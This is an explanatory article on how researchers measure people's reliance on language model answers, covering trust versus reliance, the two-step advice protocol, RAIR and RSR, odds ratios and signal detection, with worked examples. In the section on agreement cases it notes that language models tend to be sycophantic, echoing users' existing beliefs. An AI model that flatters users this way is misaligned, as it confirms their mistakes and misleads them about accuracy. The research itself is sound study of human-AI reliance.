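# Measuring how people rely on language model answers: reliance, calibration and robustness to subtle errors

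## What is measured when people rely on a model's answer

Many people now consult language models before making decisions about their health, work or money. Developers usually grade a model by its accuracy, which is the share of test questions it answers correctly with no user present. Other measures assess how the model's answers affect the people who read them. These effects matter because a person may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, so high accuracy does not guarantee good decisions.

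### Accuracy with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured the difference in a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about a person falling ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults, who read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each had the help of a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a health website they already trusted. Each group supplied 600 responses.

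When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group picked the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

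In the transcripts, chatbots talking with real users mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their final answer. The published rates imply that this happened in roughly half of such conversations or more. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

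Failing to pick the good suggestion from among the bad ones is a failure of reliance, which a measure of how people treat answers can detect. Such a measure will not detect that a user left out a symptom, because that is a failure of asking. The percentages come from tests the researchers ran between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Even if the newer models know more medicine, that does not show that the gap has narrowed. Bean and colleagues also tested the chatbots on medical licensing exam questions matched to the scenarios, and in several cases the chatbots scored above 80% where users scored below 20%.

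### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean trust in the strict sense, reliance or trustworthiness. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people working with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by asking people about it. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said that they trusted information from language models at least somewhat on topics such as health, legal matters and elections. Reliance is behaviour in which the person's decision follows the system's answer. Trustworthiness is how well the system can do what the person needs.

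Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to explain how attitudes are linked to behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape attitudes towards it, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it.

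Conversely, people may follow a chatbot's advice yet rate themselves unlikely to follow it in real life. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the researchers showed the students the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the chatbot argued against whatever the student had first thought. Students in this group switched to its answer in 61% of cases, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They later rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

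Two details of the design limit what can be concluded from this result. The chatbot's last piece of advice was right for about half of the students, so switching was not in itself a mistake. The researchers had also chosen a fifth question that each student felt especially unsure about. In a later experiment, they used a question that participants had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the rate at which participants adopted a consistently wrong chatbot's answer fell to 21%.

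A simple piece of decision theory shows why self-doubt matters so much. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a lecture on the research in this area, writes the expected value of each choice as follows:

- relying on the model: Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L
- relying on oneself: Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

Here Pm and Ph are the user's estimates of the probability that the model is right and that they are right themselves, R is the reward for a correct decision and L is the loss from a wrong one. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (Pm − Ph) × (R + L), so the user should rely on the model whenever Pm is greater than Ph. Trust affects only Pm, so a person who thinks poorly of a system may still follow it because they think even less of their own guess. This cannot fully explain the students' behaviour, because four wrong answers out of four are, if anything, a reason to choose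 the option the chatbot did not recommend. Jones and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's skill with language may have obscured its record.

Convenience also separates reliance from trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted the competence of AI systems but used them heavily because they were available at any hour and nobody would judge the question. They trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them. The interviews suggest a motive, but eight are too few to show how common it is.

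A product feature can change people's trust in a model without changing how much they rely on it, or the reverse. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and marks those that the source papers do not support. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text with this interface and with an ordinary one that provided citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using the new interface, but kept about as much of its text, so the interface would have seemed successful if only trust had been measured. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers may be wrong if they predict reliance from trust alone or infer trust from reliance alone.

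### Trust matched to capability

Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, since people can trust automation too much or too little. Their review opens with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The idea comes from older studies of machine operators, but most later work on AI starts from Lee and See's version.

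They describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. They use calibration to mean how closely a person's trust corresponds to the system's capability. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Later research on language models mostly uses the word more narrowly, for how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a system gets much better or worse and the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, someone might trust a model to tidy their grammar but not to work out a dose.

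Specificity matters most for single answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user who knows this accepts 80 of its answers without regard to their content. The user's overall trust matches the model's accuracy exactly, but on average they will accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. A more discerning user might also accept 80 answers, of which only 4 are wrong. Both users trust the model and rely on it to the same degree overall, but the second makes far better decisions.

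### From question to final decision

Every measure of reliance uses data from some point in the same sequence of events. A person has a question and usually at least a vague view of the answer. They read the model's answer and form a degree of confidence in it. They may check it against another source, and then they decide.

Few studies observe all of this. Jones and colleagues recorded the students' own answers, their confidence before and after the conversation, and their final answers, but told them not to consult outside sources. Bean and colleagues recorded the conversations and the decisions, but did not ask participants for their own answers before the chatbot helped them, so their data cannot show which participants the chatbot misled and which would have been wrong anyway. Records of real conversations miss even more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they contain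 what users type next, but mostly not users' private beliefs or later decisions.

Studies of reliance can measure three things. The first is whether users follow correct answers and reject wrong ones, which requires recording their final decision and, ideally, their own earlier view. The second is whether their confidence matches the accuracy of what they read. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% over the conversation, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The third is whether users still decide correctly when an otherwise sound answer contains a small error that changes what they should do. Researchers often plant these errors themselves so that they know where to look.

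The measures that address these questions can conveniently be called "trust-sensitive metrics". The name is not standard, and it is slightly misleading because most of them measure people's behavior rather than their trust.

### The two-by-two table and the two-step protocol

The simplest way to score reliance is to sort each case by whether the model's answer was right and whether the user accepted it. The table below does this for the two imaginary users from above, following Liao's layout.

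| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance (indiscriminate user 64, discerning user 76) | Under-reliance (16 and 4) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance (16 and 4) | Appropriate rejection (4 and 16) |

Researchers divide each count by its row total to get a rate. The indiscriminate user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 20%. For the discerning user, the rates are 20% and 5%.

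Acceptance in this table means only that the final decision agrees with the model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that such agreement does not distinguish a person who deferred to the model from one who reached the same answer alone. A user who knows the subject well and ignores the model could fall in the top left cell.

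Researchers usually measure reliance with a two-step protocol. The participant answers alone, sees the model's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer. The protocol comes from older research on human advice, where psychologists call the two parties the judge and the advisor. It lets researchers exclude cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start. In the remaining cases, keeping or changing the first answer can show whether the person relied on the model. Two common rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, are computed from these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used the two-step protocol or a longer version of it. There was much less agreement on which metrics to compute from the results.

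A switch is imperfect evidence of reliance, because an unsure person who faces the same question twice may change their mind without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of such a switch as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the person's first confidence, from 0 for wholly unsure to 1 for certain. Someone at 0.21 would switch about 40% of the time by chance, and only switching above that rate counts as the chatbot's influence. Participants also have to think before they read the chatbot's answer, which many users presumably do not do. This may make them more careful than usual, so a low rate of over-reliance in the laboratory may not hold outside it.

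The table also doesn't fit language models well, because most of the research behind it used systems that output a single label, such as a diagnosis or a risk category, which a person can only accept or reject. Liao points out that people use a page of prose in many other ways, such as adopting one part, editing another, or borrowing an idea and discarding the text. The chatbots in the medical experiment typically offered a short list in which some conditions were right and others wrong, so their replies fit neither row. Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead measured reliance by degree, counting the single-character changes between the model's draft and the participant's edited version and adjusting for length. This measures how much of the draft a person kept, but not whether the sentences they kept were true.

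## Counting when users follow right and wrong answers

The two-step protocol yields the user's first answer, the model's answer and the user's final answer to each question. With an answer key, researchers can mark each answer as right or wrong and count how often each combination occurs. Most measures of reliance are ratios of these counts. They differ mainly in which cases they use as the denominator, and that choice can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same behaviour.

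### Three users and 100 questions

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone and then sees a model's answers. Both are right on 50 questions, only the model is right on 30, only the user on 10, and neither on 10. The model's accuracy is 80% and the user's is 60%. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree on the 60 questions where both are right or both are wrong, and disagree on the other 40. For simplicity, assume the user changes an answer only when the model disagrees.

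Three users might start from this position and treat the 40 disagreements differently:

- User A switches on 24 of the 30 questions where only the model is right, and holds firm on 4 of the 10 where only the user is right.
- User B always follows the model.
- User C switches on 18 of the 30 and holds firm on all 10.

The table gives the formula for each of the common measures, the data it needs and its value for each user.

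| Measure | Formula | Data needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all questions | final answers, answer key | 78% | 80% | 78% |
| Agreement fraction | final answers matching the model's ÷ all questions | model's and final answers | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | first, model's and final answers | 75% | 100% | 45% |
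| Over-reliance rate | wrong model answers accepted ÷ wrong model answers | model's and final answers, answer key | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | right model answers rejected ÷ right model answers | model's and final answers, answer key | 7.5% | 0% | 15% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | all three answers, answer key | 70% | 75% | 70% |
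| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to a right answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the model right | all three answers, answer key | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the model wrong | all three answers, answer key | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

User A finishes with 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 right answers and user C with 50 + 18 + 10 = 78. Their final accuracy is the same, although A gave up six right answers and C gave up none. User B, who used no judgement, has the highest final accuracy.

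In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) construct a more extreme case. A model is correct 70% of the time, and users who cannot tell its correct answers from its wrong ones follow half of its answers, which gives a final accuracy of 50%. One change to the interface leads them to follow only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90% and reject only correct ones. Accuracy rises to 60% both times, but that is the best possible result for people who follow 30% of the answers and the worst possible for people who follow 90%.

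### How much users follow the model

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction are easy to collect because they need no answer key. They show how readily people follow a model, but not whether they were right to follow it. The switch fraction is stricter because it leaves out answers that matched from the start. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI system. Participants' final answers matched the system's 66.5% of the time, but participants switched to its answer in only 45.3% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it.

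Numerical answers need another measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the model. Weight of advice is the distance a person moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first estimates a repair at £400, sees a model's estimate of £600 and settles on £550, they have moved £150 of the £200 between the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down. The formula uses all three estimates but not the true value, so it doesn't measure whether the movement made the estimate more accurate. It also takes absolute values, which remove the direction of the movement, so a person who reacts against the model and drops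 to £350 scores 0.25, the same as one who rises to £450. If the first estimate equals the model's, the formula divides by zero.

### Rates that depend on the answer key

Researchers can compute the over-reliance and under-reliance rates from the two-by-two table without knowing anyone's first answer. This suits experiments in which people see the model's answer from the start, but it can produce odd results. For example, User C has an over-reliance rate of 50% despite never giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The ten wrong answers C "accepted" were on the same ten questions C had got wrong alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call the missing first answer the main problem with the older approach.

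"Over-reliance" also refers to several different quantities. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides the number of right first answers that the user gave up for wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. By this formula, user A scores 6 out of 40, or 15%, compared with 80% in the table above. If the denominator includes only the cases where the user was right at first and the model was wrong, the figure is 60%. Readers therefore need to check both formulas before comparing over-reliance rates from two experiments.

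Schoeffer and colleagues use yet another definition, in which people over-rely when they accept more answers than the model gets right and under-rely when they accept fewer. User A therefore over-relies, accepting 90 answers from a model that is right on 80, and user C under-relies slightly, accepting 78. Because this definition concerns only the quantity of reliance, neither the indiscriminate user nor the discerning user in the earlier two-by-two table over-relies, although the indiscriminate user accepted four times as many wrong answers.

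### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Accuracy after initial disagreement counts only cases in which the model could have changed the user's mind. It still gives users A and C the same score, 28 out of 40, because it adds together two kinds of success. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates them into RAIR and RSR, developing an idea from *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). RAIR measures how often a user who is initially wrong accepts the model's correct answer, and RSR measures how often a user who is initially right keeps their answer when the model is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each.

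The two measures together distinguish the two users. User A is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. User C is harder to correct but keeps every right answer when the model is wrong.

The two rates also show what it takes for a person to improve on the model. Write CA for the number of cases where the user was first wrong and the model right, and IA for the number where the user was first right and the model wrong. If nothing changes where they agreed, then:

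right final answers = model's right answers + RSR × IA − (1 − RAIR) × CA

The second term counts the model's mistakes that the user avoided, and the third counts the right answers that the user rejected. User A avoids 0.4 × 10 = 4 mistakes and rejects 0.2 × 30 = 6 right answers, so A scores 78, two below the model's 80. User C avoids 10 mistakes and rejects 12 right answers, and also scores 78. Someone with A's RAIR and C's RSR would score 84.

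Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Their definition is based on the outcome, while the term usually means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. None of the three users meets their standard. User B cannot meet it with any model, because a person who copies every answer can only equal the model's accuracy.

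### Three views of the same eight patterns

The user's first answer, the model's answer and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis group research by how it labels these combinations. The traditional view considers only the model's answer and the final answer. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, labels only the four combinations in which either the user's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both. The dominance view labels all eight. It comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which studies how far a technology overrides a person's judgement, for better or worse. The last column of the table shows how many of user A's 100 questions fall into each combination.

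| First | Model | Final | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | User A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | – | detrimental reliance | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
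| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | – | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial reliance | 50 |

The dominance labels can mislead readers who know the other two vocabularies. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that a user who was wrong adopted the model's right answer, which is not an error in either of the other views. What most authors call over-reliance is "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view if the user was wrong from the start, and "detrimental over-reliance" otherwise.

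The table also assumes that when the user and the system are both wrong, they gave the same answer. In multiple-choice tests such as the one He and colleagues used, they can choose different wrong options. Such cases are disagreements, so they count toward the switch fraction and the accuracy after initial disagreement, but not toward RAIR or RSR.

Of the 22 studies in the review, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen report final accuracy, 13 the over-reliance rate, ten RAIR and nine RSR. The agreement fraction and the under-reliance rate each appear in eight. Raees and Papangelis also give eight for the switch fraction, but their list includes only seven studies. Five studies report accuracy after initial disagreement, and one reports weight of advice.

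RAIR and RSR date only from 2022. Ten studies already report RAIR, but most come from a small group of researchers. He and Gadiraju co-wrote five of them, and Schemmer led two more. Thirteen studies measure over-reliance, while eight measure under-reliance. This gap matters because an interface that made people reject every answer would have an over-reliance rate of zero, and would look successful in a study that reported nothing else.

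### Odds ratios in place of rates

The dominance view comes with its own formulas. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define automation bias as an odds ratio. If N is the number of cases, G the number of right first answers that the user gave up for the model's wrong ones and K the number that the user kept against a wrong model, then:

automation bias = G ÷ (N − G) × (N − K) ÷ K

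For user A this is 6/94 × 96/4, or about 1.53. A value above 1 means that the model's errors misled the user more often than the user resisted them. A matching ratio, self-anchoring bias, compares the right corrections that the user refused with those the user accepted. User A scores 0.20 and user C 0.62, both below 1 because both users accepted more right corrections than they refused.

Campagner and colleagues applied these ratios to four studies of doctors reading medical images and heart traces. In two of the studies, final decisions matched the AI's advice about equally often, at 71% for 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 72% for seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures. But self-anchoring bias was 6.94 among the radiologists, who refused most right corrections, and 0.20 among the orthopaedists, who accepted most of them. The agreement percentages don't show this difference.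 The 0.20 comes from only 12 X-ray images per doctor, so its exact size means little.

They also argue that the odds ratio is statistically steadier than RSR because it draws on all N cases. The example gives little support to this. Dividing 6 by 4 gives 1.5, and including the other 90 questions only raises it to 1.53, so the information still comes from ten cases. They are also wrong that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0. User B has an RSR of 0, which makes K zero and the ratio infinite. The ratio is 1 when the user resists exactly half of the model's errors.

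### An experiment with hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tried out RAIR and RSR on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. After giving a first answer and a confidence rating, the participant saw a computer program's verdict and could change the answer. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the program, highlighted to show the strength and direction of their effect. Each correct final answer earned a 12-cent bonus.

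The program was a simple text classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, to get enough wrong advice to study. They told participants roughly how the program worked but not how accurate it was, and they gave no feedback after two practice reviews.

RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR did not differ significantly, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points between first and final answers in the group without highlighting and rose by 2.5 points in the group with it. Final accuracy was only 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it. Neither group did significantly better with the program than alone, so neither showed appropriate reliance by the researchers' definition.

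Participants in the group without highlighting switched to the program's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so they usually kept their first answer whether the advice was good or bad. The researchers interpret the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but anyone who seldom changes their mind will have a high RSR. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses both rates but warns that a user who strongly resists AI may avoid misleading advice and also miss useful corrections. Guo, Hullman and colleagues object more generally that such counts do not separate how readily people accept advice from how well they judge it.

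With highlighting, the corresponding figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, so the explanations may have helped people recognise good advice, though the evidence for this is thin. Casolin and colleagues later compared several styles of explanation in experiments with 274 people and found that none of them improved any form of reliance. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, though they seemed to make the program's predictions easier to understand.

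Attitudes also mattered in the hotel experiment, where participants who reported more trust in the program had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They accepted more of both correct and incorrect advice, as one would expect if trust makes people less resistant to advice in general without improving their judgement. The highlighting had no detectable effect on trust.

People may be reluctant to switch partly because of the protocol. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that committing to a first answer could anchor people to it and explain the low RAIR. They propose instead estimating the first answer from data on how people answer the same questions without help. Researchers could then show the advice immediately, but they would only have a prediction of each participant's first answer.

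### When the user and the model first agree

RAIR and RSR leave out every question on which the user and the model first gave the same answer, which removes 60 questions in the 100-question example. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the user keeps the shared answer, nobody can observe whether they relied on the model or on themselves. If the user changes it, the final answer follows neither the model's answer nor the user's first one. When the shared answer was wrong and the final one is right, they see the result as a product of collaboration more than of reliance. Later experimenters have accepted the argument, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule.

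These are good reasons if the aim is to find out when a model changed someone's mind, but a model can also do harm by confirming a mistake. A person with a shaky wrong answer may stop looking for a better one once the model repeats it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what users already believe, and that users may take this agreement as a sign that an answer is accurate.

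Suppose that user A includes a first answer in each question, and that the model agrees with A's wrong answer on 15 of the 30 questions where it would otherwise have corrected it. Those 15 now count as questions that both got wrong. If A treats the remaining disagreements as before, switching to the model's answer on 12 of 15 and keeping the first answer on 4 of 10, RAIR is still 0.8 and RSR is still 0.4, but final accuracy falls from 78% to 66%.

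Campagner and colleagues restore the cases in which the user and the model agree by asking users for their confidence before and after the advice. They count reliance as good if both are right and the user becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the user becomes less confident. They add these cases to those in which the user ended up right despite a disagreement or a shared error, and divide the sum by the total number of recommendations.

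The result is a single score that uses every case, but some cases lower it even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. A doctor who gives a right answer with the highest possible confidence cannot become more confident when the model agrees, yet the case still counts in the denominator.

### Accurate models leave few cases

RSR uses only the questions that the model gets wrong and the user first gets right. These questions become rare as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, and a user's first answer is right 60% of the time whether or not the model is right, 100 questions will contain about 1.2 usable cases. A researcher would need to ask one person nearly 1,700 questions to collect 20 cases.

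The shortage already appears in experiments with far less accurate systems. He and colleagues gave participants two batches of six questions and set the system to be wrong on two in each batch. A participant's RSR for one batch could therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined if the participant's first answers to the two questions the system got wrong were also both wrong. Among people who had correctly estimated their own performance on the first batch, the mean RSR was 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.47. The standard deviation would have been about 0.49 if every one of them had scored exactly 0 or 1, so nearly all the scores were 0 or 1.

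RAIR was based on more cases, and it varied with how participants judged their own performance. Those who overestimated their performance had a mean RAIR of 0.27, compared with 0.58 for those who judged it correctly and 0.65 for those who underestimated it. The participants who overestimated themselves were thus more likely to reject correct answers that would have helped them.

In the hotel experiment, each person judged eight reviews on which the program was right and eight on which it was wrong. If participants did about equally well alone on both sets, about four cases went into each person's RAIR and about four into their RSR. Averages over 100 people are much steadier, though results from small samples can still be misleading. In an earlier pretest, the same team saw signs that explanations lowered RSR, but the effect was no longer significant with more participants.

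Researchers can get more cases by choosing questions that the model gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but accuracy figures from such a sample don't describe ordinary use. A participant who copied the program's answers would have scored 50% on the selected reviews, slightly worse than participants did alone, compared with 86% on an ordinary sample.

RAIR and RSR transfer better because each is a rate within one kind of case, so a researcher can apply it to a different mix of cases. If the group without highlighting kept the same rates on an ordinary sample, and its mistakes were unrelated to the program's, its final accuracy would be about 65%, roughly 21 points below that of a person who copied the program. This calculation assumes that people treat a program that errs one time in seven the same way as one that errs half the time. Participants in this experiment received almost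 no feedback, so they had little chance to notice the difference, but people who use a model every day do notice its record.

### Free-text answers

Like the two-by-two table, these counts are hard to apply to prose, because people seldom simply accept or reject it. Raees and Papangelis point out that generated text often has no fixed right answer to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also consult language models about life choices, creative work and moral questions, which may have no right answer at all.

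Even a factual question can get a reply that doesn't fit the table. For example, someone asks which of two painkillers to take, and the model names the right one but gives a dose that is too high. If the person buys that painkiller but follows the dose on the packet, they have accepted a right claim and rejected a wrong one in the same reply. A researcher could score each claim separately, but would then need the person's first opinion on every claim to calculate RAIR and RSR, and most people have no opinion about a dose until they read one.

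A conversation can also make it unclear which view is the user's first answer. A user may start with half an idea, ask three follow-up questions and change their mind between the second and the third. The researcher must then choose, and both RAIR and RSR depend on that choice.

The usual solution is to let the model write freely but have the user choose from fixed options before and after the exchange. The experiment in which students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot worked this way. The two-step protocol and all its formulas then apply again, but this design leaves out requests that do not end in a choice, such as drafting a letter or summarising a contract.

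## Separating the ability to judge answers from the readiness to accept them

Users A and C from the 100-question example had the same final accuracy, but A had trouble telling good answers from bad, while C was reluctant to accept even good ones. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two faults. Signal detection theory and decision theory each provide a way to separate them, but the resulting diagnoses sometimes differ.

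### A threshold between two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory comes from research on the senses. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a listener who must decide whether a burst of white noise contains a tone. A real tone usually gives more evidence than noise alone, but the evidence varies, so some bursts of pure noise seem more like a tone than some real tones do. The listener therefore cannot avoid every mistake and can only choose how much evidence to require before reporting a tone. Requiring less catches more tones but also produces more false alarms.

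The same reasoning applies to a user whose first answer differs from the model's. The model's answer leaves an impression of being more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. The user accepts any answer that passes a personal threshold. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Researchers calculate two rates:

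- hit rate (H) = right answers accepted ÷ disagreements in which the model was right
- false-alarm rate (F) = wrong answers accepted ÷ disagreements in which the model was wrong

With two possible answers per question, H is the same as RAIR and F is 1 − RSR, so the theory needs no new data. What it adds is a way of combining the two rates. It assumes that the impressions left by right answers and by wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same width. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

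- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for users who accept answers readily and positive for those who are reluctant to accept them. User A has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.6, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and c is −0.55.

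The rates from the hotel-review experiment give d′ = 0.04 and c = 0.56 for participants without highlighting, and d′ = 0.23 and c = 0.39 for those with it.

The separation is useful only if d′ stays the same when a person becomes more or less willing to accept answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models that judged whether texts were written by AI. The models were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should change only the criterion. Excluding comparisons in which a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 remaining comparisons, and d′ did so in three. The assumption therefore held approximately for models, which is only indirect evidence about people.

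### The correction for rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail for users B and C because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. User C's false-alarm rate of 0 makes d′ infinite. User B's hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, so d′ is one infinity minus another, which is undefined. Rates of 0 or 1 are common when each person sees only a few wrong answers.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, recommend the log-linear correction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases before dividing. User B's hit rate becomes 30.5/31 and the false-alarm rate becomes 10.5/11.

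| User | H | F | d′ | c | Corrected d′ | Corrected c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 0.58 | −0.52 |
| B | 1 | 1 | undefined | −∞ | 0.45 | −1.92 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 1.94 | 0.72 |

The corrected figures make B look almost as discerning as A, although B accepted everything and so showed no discernment. Half a case matters more among the 10 wrong answers than among the 30 right ones, so the correction pulls the false-alarm rate further from 1 than the hit rate. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, B's d′ would be 0. A user who rejected everything in this example would get a d′ of −0.45.

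The problem grows with the model's accuracy. If the model were right in 95 of 100 disagreements, someone who accepted every answer would have a corrected d′ of 1.18, twice A's score. Another common correction, used in *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition*, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, but it would still give B a d′ of 0.48. Researchers can guard against this illusion by calculating what someone who accepted everything would score on the same questions. They can also test each person on more wrong answers. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several test items.

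### Where the threshold should be

A neutral threshold is not always best. If the model is usually right when it disagrees with the user, the user should accept even a fairly unconvincing answer. The best threshold also depends on the harm each kind of error does. For example, accepting a wrong dose may do more harm than rejecting a right one.

Peh and colleagues give a standard formula for the best threshold. They treat an error as the signal to detect, so the formula has to be turned round for a user who is deciding whether to accept advice:

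β = (wrong ÷ right) × (gain from rejecting a wrong answer + loss from accepting it) ÷ (gain from accepting a right answer + loss from rejecting it)

Here "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of disagreements in which the model is wrong and right. The user should accept an answer if its degree of convincingness is at least β times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. In the 100-question example, the model is right in 30 disagreements and wrong in 10. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, β is one third, so the user should accept an answer unless its degree of convincingness is more than three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, β rises to 1, so the neutral threshold is best.

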